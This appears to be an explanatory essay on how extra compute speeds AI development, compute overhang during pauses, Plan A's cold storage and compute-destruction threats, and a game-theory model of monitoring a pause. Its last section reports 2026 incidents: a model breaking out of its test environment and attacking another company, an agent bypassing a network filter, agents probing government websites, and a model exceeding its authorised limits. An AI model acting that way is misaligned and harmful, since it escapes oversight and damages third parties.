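Safety testing delays a public release, and parts of it depend on outside testers and on time spent watching how a model behaves. It doesn't have to delay internal use, so a developer in a secret breakout could use a new model for research the day training ended, unless its own rules required tests first.

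| Limit | First weeks of a surge | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | Binds for any new large run | Eases once the first enlarged run has finished |
| Experiments that depend on earlier results | Binds, since few results are in | Eases slowly, as more rounds finish |
| Data and training environments | Binds little while prepared material lasts | Binds more as that material runs out |
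| Faults at a new scale | Binds strongly | Eases as engineers fix them |
| Researchers' attention | Binds once the queue of planned experiments is empty | Eases with hiring or with capable AI agents |
| Safety testing | Rarely matters, as there is no new model to release | Binds before each release |

Extra compute would help a developer with a long queue of planned experiments from the first day. It would help little for weeks if the developer had already run every experiment its researchers could think of. In general, a single power law probably overstates the gain in the first weeks of a surge.

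Gan's elasticity may also overstate the speedup from very large surges. Suppose 60 per cent of the time needed to develop a model shrinks in proportion to compute and the rest stays fixed. With 1.87 times the compute, the project goes 1.39 times as fast, very close to what Gan's elasticity gives. With ten times the compute, it goes only 2.2 times as fast, compared with 3.2 under Gan's assumption and 5 under the AI Futures Project's. No amount of compute could make it go more than 2.5 times as fast.

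### Is compute or labour the bottleneck?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a company can replace one input with another. If researchers' wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute, a company will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either slows the work.

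*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the wages, headcounts and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first version measures research compute in raw FLOP and gives σ = 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute replace each other easily. The second measures it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding only researchers or only experiments does not speed up research.

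The two versions give different results because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But their largest models grew even faster, which made each experiment near that size more expensive.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A different constant ratio would give the same estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

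This assumption is a particular problem for the second version, which explains research compute per employee partly by training compute. Research compute is calculated as training compute divided by three, so once the regression controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in headcount. The near-zero result may therefore partly reflect how Whitfill and Wu built the data.

The answer matters less for a surge of ordinary size than the debate suggests. The table applies Whitfill and Wu's formula to a developer that adds compute but no researchers, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

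| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort at 1.87× compute | Research effort at 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first version) | 1.41 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 3.2 |
| 0.83 | 1.35 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 0 (closest possible value to the second version) | 1.00 | 1.0 |

With 1.87 times as much compute, the estimated speedup hardly changes for elasticities of substitution between 0.83 and 2.58. The elasticity measures how easily compute and researchers' labour can replace each other. Modellers often set it to 1, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, does the same. The surge is worthless only if the elasticity is near zero and compute was not the input in short supply. If researchers had been waiting for chips, their work could go up to 1.87 times as fast.

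In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers the opposite case, in which AI supplies unlimited labour and compute stays fixed. In an example where σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.83, the pace of software progress levels off at about 30 times today's. So even if compute is a bottleneck in the long run, software progress may speed up a great deal before reaching that limit.

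A formula fitted to small changes may also fail for large ones. Researchers with more labour than compute can change how they work, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the compute for one full-size run is enough for a thousand tests. But small tests aren't always reliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale, at about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements evidently help only in large runs, so researchers testing on small models would miss them.

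Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Developers could run the survey in an afternoon. No answers have been published, though the question about twice the compute is almost exactly the one this estimate needs.

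### When extra compute also supplies the labour

AI agents that write code and run experiments change how much extra compute speeds up development, because a developer can then use chips to supply research labour. Forecasting models already account for this. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that earlier models of AI progress treated compute for experiments and compute for automated research as separate inputs.

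The earlier assumptions were that compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, and that one per cent more effort raises the pace of development by 0.7 per cent. The hypothetical developer increases its compute 1.87-fold and splits the extra between experiments and agents in the same proportions as before.

| Share of research labour that agents supply at the start | Pace after the surge |
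|---|---|
| None | 1.34 |
| Half | 1.46 |
| All | 1.55 |

With no agents, the elasticity is 0.47. When agents supply all the labour, every input grows with compute and the elasticity rises to 0.7, the same as the AI Futures Project's figure. That match results from the assumed numbers, but the elasticity should generally rise as agents do more of the research, making a given reserve of chips worth more.

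Developers are clearly shifting compute toward AI coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, we can't tell whether it is now large. In surveys collected by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimate their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimate theirs at about 4 times. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

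Agents also help more with tasks that have a quick, clear measure of success, such as making a piece of code run faster. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and agents make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary gain a growth spurt. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that loss and repetition grow as developers apply more compute and agents to a problem. If so, the table's last row is too optimistic.

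A larger uncertainty is whether a lead would grow by itself, as a developer that gets a better model sooner uses it to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would keep accelerating, even without more compute or staff, if each additional ECI point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Even the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic works out to only about 9 per cent a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

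Below that threshold, the lead from a surge is limited. The calibration implies that, ignoring the loop, a lasting rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms more efficient by about the same proportion. If the hypothetical developer could hold its 90-day ratio of 1.87 indefinitely, its research effort would be 1.52 times as high. Its algorithms would eventually be 1.52 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, a lead of about four and a half months at the threefold annual improvement the calibration assumes.

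Above the threshold, a lead of a few weeks could become decisive. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that two of its researchers, who co-authored the paper, can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The return per point has probably been rising, so the 9 per cent figure may already be out of date.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Part of that effect comes from a richer economy paying for more research, a process far too slow to matter in a 90-day surge.

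### Developers whose compute rose quickly

xAI is the best example of what a sudden increase in compute can do. It built Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, before it trained Grok 3, and it said it had given the model ten times the compute of earlier leading models. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than two years after the company was founded, an early version was at the top of a public leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous answers. Within six weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released strong competitors.

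For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI put the extra compute into reinforcement learning and said it had used over ten times as much as before. The model scored about 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, nearly double the best previous score by a commercial model. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. By 2026, xAI's president was calling its training performance embarrassingly low, and the company was renting much of its compute to rivals.

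A very large cluster took xAI, a new company, to the frontier in under two years but did not keep it there. Part of that speed came from catching up, because xAI could use methods that others had published and hire people who had built earlier models. A leader would not have these advantages, so it would have gained less from the same increase in compute.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also from February 2025, shows that the gains from more compute depend heavily on how it is used. OpenAI called it its largest model yet but did not disclose the training compute, which outside estimates put at roughly ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 gave more correct answers to factual questions than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and fewer made-up ones. But it solved only about 37 per cent of the problems on a competition mathematics test, against 87 per cent for o3-mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI had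 trained to reason at length. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers that July.

The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.5 in one respect, because OpenAI had not given it the same reasoning training. The extra compute did make a better general model, but a developer that had spent it on reinforcement learning would have gained far more on mathematics and coding, the skills most useful for AI research. The engineers in the April 2025 discussion also said that data had begun to limit them more than compute did.

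DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, on DeepSeek's own tests, despite using far less training compute. DeepSeek reports that it trained the model in late 2024 in just under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's rough figure. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, or 11 to 12 times as much.

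Ordinary algorithmic progress explains some of the gap. Published estimates of its rate range from about 3 to 10 times a year, or a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 over five months. That leaves a factor of 4 to 7 for DeepSeek's particular choices, such as a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the experiments that came before the final run, and its researchers could learn from what others had published. A low-compute developer can evidently match last year's frontier with relatively little compute, but the case is weak evidence of how fast it could have moved beyond that frontier, and DeepSeek complained of a shortage of chips.

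Meta, by contrast, struggled in 2025 for reasons other than a shortage of chips. It had one of the world's largest fleets when it released two Llama 4 models that April, but it had used only about 7.4 million H100-hours to train them, compared with roughly 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Many developers found the models disappointing. Meta had also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it.

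Meta then set up a new lab, hired researchers from its rivals at great expense and rebuilt its training methods. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark and said that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two 2025 models, with less than a tenth of the compute. This is Meta's own claim, and Maverick was a weak baseline. Meta has not said how much of the improvement came from the new researchers and how much from the experiments they could run on its larger fleet.

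## Compute that accumulates during a pause

If developers stop building stronger models while chipmakers keep delivering chips, every month of the pause adds to the compute that developers could use afterwards. Some critics of pauses conclude that capability would jump as soon as development resumed, cancelling much of the delay and leaving less time to deal with each new model. This overhang argument has four premises:

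- chips keep accumulating during the pause;
- developers can use those chips for development when it ends;
- compute was what limited progress before the pause;
- nothing slows the use of the extra compute.

*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post by the research group AI Impacts, examines the questions that determine whether the argument holds. The answers depend heavily on how long the pause lasts and what it forbids.

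### Testing the premises

A pause could reduce chip accumulation, because a developer barred from training larger models has less reason to buy chips. Suppose the hypothetical developer's fleet would normally grow from 1,000,000 to 3,300,000 H100e in a year, with half of the new chips going to development. If it cancelled the chips meant for development, it would end the year with 2,150,000 H100e, about a third fewer. Over a longer pause, chipmakers would also build fewer factories.

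Chip buyers would adjust slowly to a pause because they order chips a year or more ahead and sign compute contracts that last for years. Demand for existing models would also keep growing. A pause of a few months would therefore hardly affect chip deliveries. A pause of several years could reduce them a great deal, unless investors expected it to end soon and bought chips in preparation.

The developer would probably use most of the new chips to serve customers during the pause, and could not switch all of them to training at once. Some would be committed to customers under contract, and others would lack the network links for a large training run. But a developer that knew when the pause would end could link its clusters, test them on permitted work and warn customers in advance, which would remove much of the delay of an unplanned surge.

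The importance of compute is harder to judge. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a developer's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 7.8 points when training compute grows 3.3-fold, and by about 7.1 points when algorithms become three times as efficient. A normal year might bring both. If all research stopped for a year while compute grew as usual, the first large run afterwards could recover the 7.8 points from compute but not the 7.1 from algorithms, because nobody would have done the experiments. That would bring capability about halfway back to its old trend.

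Research would go faster after the pause than before it, but no faster than it would have gone by then without a pause. Unused chip time is lost, so the developer would stay roughly a year behind in its methods.

A pause that banned only large training runs would lead to a bigger jump, because researchers could keep improving their methods with small models. If the roughly 1.5-fold yearly gain from better algorithms for small models carried over to large ones, it would add 2.6 points, and the first large run would recover about 70 per cent of the lost year.

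Regulators could slow the use of the extra compute by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. If the limit started at the size allowed before the pause and doubled every three months, a developer with 3.3 times the compute would need about five months to use it all in one run. Faults that appear only at a new scale would slow the developer further. But this approach works only if the pause ends on schedule. If the pause collapses because one party has broken it, there may be no one able to enforce the limits.

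### Other technologies that stopped and restarted

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023), also from AI Impacts, looks for technologies that paused and then quickly returned to their earlier trend, and finds no clear examples. This counts against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, although few technologies have stopped for years while their main input kept growing.

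The navies of the 1920s and 1930s are a disputed case. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. A second treaty extended the pause for the three largest navies until the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. It was about 50% larger than HMS Hood, the largest warship in service when the first treaty was signed.

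Britain had already designed ships of about 48,000 tons by 1921, including some with 18-inch guns, but cancelled them because of the treaty. If construction had never stopped, navies might well have reached the Yamato's size before Japan completed that ship in 1941. Naval budgets also rose in the late 1930s as war approached, so the end of the treaties was not the only reason for bigger ships.

The naval pause also shrank the industry that supplied navies. By 1938 Britain had so little capacity to make thick armour that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia. This supports the objection that pausing an activity lowers demand for its inputs. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because few buyers other than navies wanted battleship armour, whereas AI chips would still have millions of customers during a pause.

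### Why Plan A lets compute grow

Some proposals would deliberately build up compute during a pause. The best known is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in its *AI 2040* scenario (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). The project supposes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without such a plan. Under Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and hold back research into new algorithms while compute keeps growing. Capability still rises, mainly because models use more compute, until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts and the two countries pause. They resume development in 2040.

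The deal depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes joint control over the supply of new chips, and audited data centres for both new and existing chips. Under the plan's figures, which Forethought quotes, the world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, defends this growth in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. He does so partly because governments can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget an algorithm, so every later model could still use a new method that turned out to be dangerous.

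He also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI rather than larger versions of familiar ones. The techniques that developers use to control their models may fail on a new design, but are more likely to keep working on a larger model of an existing design.

Developers could also use extra compute to run safer but less efficient designs. Many current models reason in written steps that people can read. Future models might instead reason in internal numbers, which some researchers call "neuralese", because this takes less compute. If readable reasoning needed ten times the compute, a developer whose compute grew fivefold a year could make up the difference in about 17 months. With a fixed number of chips, the same choice would reduce the developer's effective compute by nine tenths for as long as it kept the safer design.

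The plan's supporters also worry about secret projects. In a reply to *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the Plan A project, one commenter notes that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. The Plan A project estimates that a well-run Chinese project, begun a year before the deal, could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. Such a project would benefit from every published algorithm, but not from a new data centre under inspection.

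### Cold storage

If the deal failed, both countries could race with far more compute than they had in 2029. Plan A therefore divides chips into two groups. The data centres built after the deal would be easy for the rival country to destroy. A smaller reserve in "cold storage" would survive, so that each side could return to roughly its position before the deal.

Forethought gives the shares of each country in the plan:

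| Holder | Share of all compute in 2040 | Share of cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

The shares of compute in cold storage match how compute was distributed before the deal. If the reserve's total size also matched the pre-deal total, it would be a tiny fraction of the world's compute by 2040, because Plan A has the world's total grow roughly 10,000-fold from 2030. The reserve is meant to be that small, so that a race starting with the surviving chips would begin about as slowly as one in 2030, though everyone would know more about building AI.

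Cold storage works only if the other chips really disappear. If they don't, the reserve becomes a small addition to a huge surge.

### The dry tinder criticism

Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the accumulated compute to dry tinder stacked outside a city while people hold back a fire. At the quoted growth rate, compute grows about 126-fold in three years, which Forethought rounds to 100. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times as fast. By 2040 compute has grown another hundredfold, which brings the total speed-up to 5⁴, or about 600 times. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

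The result is sensitive to both assumptions. The table shows it for two research elasticities and three growth rates, including the recent 3.3-fold and 2.6-fold rates for the world's compute stock.

| Growth of compute | Compute after three years | Time for a year's progress, elasticity 0.5 | Time for a year's progress, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5-fold a year (Plan A) | 100 times | 37 days | 15 days |
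| 3.3-fold a year | 36 times | 61 days | 30 days |
| 2.6-fold a year | 18 times | 87 days | 49 days |

Kokotajlo gave a milder example than Davidson's, telling 80,000 Hours that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

The figure for 2040 is much less believable. A commenter on the Forethought essay points out that some steps take a fixed time, however much compute is available. If such steps made up just 5 per cent of the year's work, the explosion would take about 32 days with Davidson's 25-fold speed-up and 19 days with his 600-fold one. Still, 19 days would leave governments very little time to understand what was happening and respond.

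Unused algorithms would also accumulate under Plan A. Companies could still do research, but they would have to publish it, and a group of governments would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once. Over time, more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to attempt this, and the deal would fail if any one of them did.

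How much this should worry someone depends on how dangerous they think AI is without a deal. If a fast intelligence explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly end in catastrophe, making it faster changes little. But if, without a deal, compute shortages would prevent an explosion and the risk would be only 10 per cent, Plan A could create a new danger.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

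The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address the dry tinder problem. Each country's new chips would need regular codes from the other country to keep working. The United States would also put its new data centres near China, for example in Mongolia, while China would put its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could stop sending codes or seize the other's sites, and the owners would probably destroy their chips before losing them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on data centres near American or Chinese cities.

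For this to work, governments would have to notice a violation in time. At the speeds Davidson describes, even a delay of several days could be too long. The violator could meanwhile copy its new models and methods to a safe place, then use them to get ahead when both sides rebuilt. Kokotajlo replies that Plan A would make the activity of research data centres public in real time, so rival companies and governments could monitor it. That would help against a developer that openly changed its research, but less against one that had tampered with the records.

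The destruction might also fail, because a violator could disable the code system and send troops to defend its sites. The arrangement becomes more complicated when a third power catches up. If Europe put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither could destroy all of Europe's compute alone, and each would have to rely on the other to destroy the rest.

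Davidson's greatest doubt is whether governments would carry out the threat. A country that punished a violation would lose its own data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear first strike would here discourage enforcement. That loss would do more harm as the economy came to depend on AI. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the violator could otherwise replace its compute quickly.

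China would have a further reason to hesitate to attack. In 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but just a tenth as much if both had only their cold storage left. It might therefore prefer to race with the compute it had. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to attack without human approval. That might remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of the world's economy.

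Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous but thinks this is useful, because governments would destroy compute only to stop something worse, not over a trade dispute. He also accepts that a country might call its rivals' bluff, for instance if its companies had made enough progress on safety that the danger seemed modest. He thinks this would still be better than an uncontrolled race, because it would follow several years of slower progress. His reply is persuasive if governments judge the danger well, but he says his main concern is poor judgement by regulators.

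*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that the plan explains how each side could destroy the other's compute but includes almost no procedures for making joint decisions. This matters because many disputes would be about research whose danger was unclear.

### Freezing chips instead of algorithms

Davidson's alternative reverses Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, developers would know more but have few additional chips, and building more would take time. A gigawatt site takes one to two years even in good conditions, so rivals would have warning that they wouldn't have if the chips already existed.

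Davidson also argues that freezing chips first keeps more options open. Governments could still allow more data centres if they later found that new algorithms were too dangerous. But if they began by building chips and then found that they could not verify how the chips were used, they would have to destroy extremely valuable property. Davidson leans towards starting with a freeze but isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

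Software progress would also reach secret projects more easily. Developers could reduce this leakage with better security, or with algorithms that work well only at large scale or on particular chips. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter was unconvinced, arguing that software progress would be less predictable than compute growth and that governments would find it harder to agree on which research was safe.

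The two sides disagree less than the names of their plans suggest. Kokotajlo called the alternative "very reasonable" and said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres but allowed more algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* says that a version that limits compute is worth working out in detail and might be easier to enforce.

The choice therefore depends largely on how likely the deal is to fail. Plan A is better if the deal lasts, because it provides more compute for safety and the economy, but a freeze does less harm if the deal collapses. Since nobody has shown that two governments would destroy each other's data centres, the case for limiting new chips at the start looks stronger, at least until someone has tested the alternative.

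Kokotajlo also suggested a milder rule that the United States could adopt alone, which would require developers to spend 80 per cent of their compute on customers and 20 per cent on research and training. He guessed that it might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Cutting research from half of compute to a fifth would slow it by 37 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 47 per cent at 0.7, both within his range. However, the compute moved to customers would remain in reserve. The hypothetical developer would have to cut its development compute from 350,000 to 160,000 H100e, and could more than double it again if the rule ended.

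### How long an agreement could last

Gan models a pause in which two countries stop capability research but continue safety research. One country leads by six months. Compute doubles every six months, so with an elasticity of 0.5, its productive capacity doubles every year. Gan asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed capability research while the leader remained paused.

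At the start of the pause the answer is 12 months, twice the original lead. The follower advances by its own research and by "diffusion", which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes a lot at first and very little near the end. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is:

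catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio, at the time the leader stops, of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. If diffusion provides most of the follower's progress, catching up takes much longer than would be expected from the original lead.

During the pause the capability gap stays the same, but the follower's compute grows. A follower that breaks out later therefore has more research capacity and needs less time to catch up. Gan treats the leader's response window as this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's own program.

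The next question is how much monitoring would discourage a breakout. Gan assigns each outcome a value for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a race 1.0 and an unanswered breakout 3.2. If the leader discovers the breakout in time, it restarts and the result is a race. Let q be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month while a breakout is under way, and let w be the window in months. The chance of discovering the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−qw). The follower has no reason to cheat if restraint is worth at least as much as this gamble, which requires:

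q ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27q, while restraint raises it by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither will accept q above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up, months | Monitoring needed, findings per month | Value of restraint after paying for it | Can cooperation last? |
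|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement. A fixed deadline for inspectors to find violations would fail even sooner if it were too long. For example, a ten-month deadline would be short enough to catch a breakout in time at the start of the pause, but too long for one that began at month 12.

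In this model, the minimum level of monitoring gives a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to deter cheating by making it unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The inputs are illustrative. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without evidence to estimate them, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Changing them moves the date a long way:

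| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the game covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do equally good safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

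The model also counts it as a decisive loss if the follower overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for 36 months would fall behind such a follower but, after restarting, would still be first to reach AI better than top experts in every field. The date when the follower overtakes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

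The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. Under the scenario's own risk assumptions, a race begun at the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, so the leader would rather let the follower advance than race. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Under these assumptions, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

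Growing compute shortens the window, and this result depends least on these choices. By month 18.9 the follower's research capacity has roughly tripled. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock did recently, tripling that capacity would take about 27 months. At 1.6-fold a year, the middle of Plan A's range for the late 2030s, it would take about 57 months, nearly as long as the plan's five-year pause. These rough conversions, which leave everything else in the model unchanged, suggest that Plan A's slower growth after 2033 matters at least as much as its compute destruction.

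Plan A would also bring China's compute much closer to America's, which has the opposite effect. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. A complete freeze on chips would keep the window from shrinking for this reason, although continued software progress might still shorten it.

### The pauses of 2026

Real pauses have so far been much shorter and narrower. 80,000 Hours describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer, and OpenAI stopped more in September.

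OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in August the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at products for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published three days later, says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

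The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing American government websites.

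| Pause | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at products | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | The environments after several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | No date given; OpenAI wanted more safeguards first |

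Neither company is known to have said what it did with the freed chips. They may have sat idle, served customers or run other experiments. The August and summer pauses covered particular kinds of training, so researchers could probably use many of the chips for other development work. If they did, the pauses would have changed what the companies worked on without reducing their development compute by much.

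No catch-up was visible afterwards, but it would have been hard to detect. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run could start. Epoch AI gives the model an ECI score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the recent trend of 14 to 15. At that rate, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from the normal difference between one model and the next. It is also unclear whether Astra used the delayed run.

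Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so its pause did not stop new models either. Both companies may have finished most of the training for these releases before they paused. OpenAI's later decision had, or at least coincided with, a clearer effect. The company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

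Even with a reserve, a developer could not easily make up for a pause like OpenAI's in August. Suppose the hypothetical developer stopped a reinforcement learning run on 100,000 H100e for two weeks and left the chips idle. It would lose 1.4 million chip-days, which its seven-day surge capacity of 95,000 H100e could replace in about 15 days. But if each round of attempts took ten hours, the run would also miss 33 rounds, and extra chips would not speed up the next 33.
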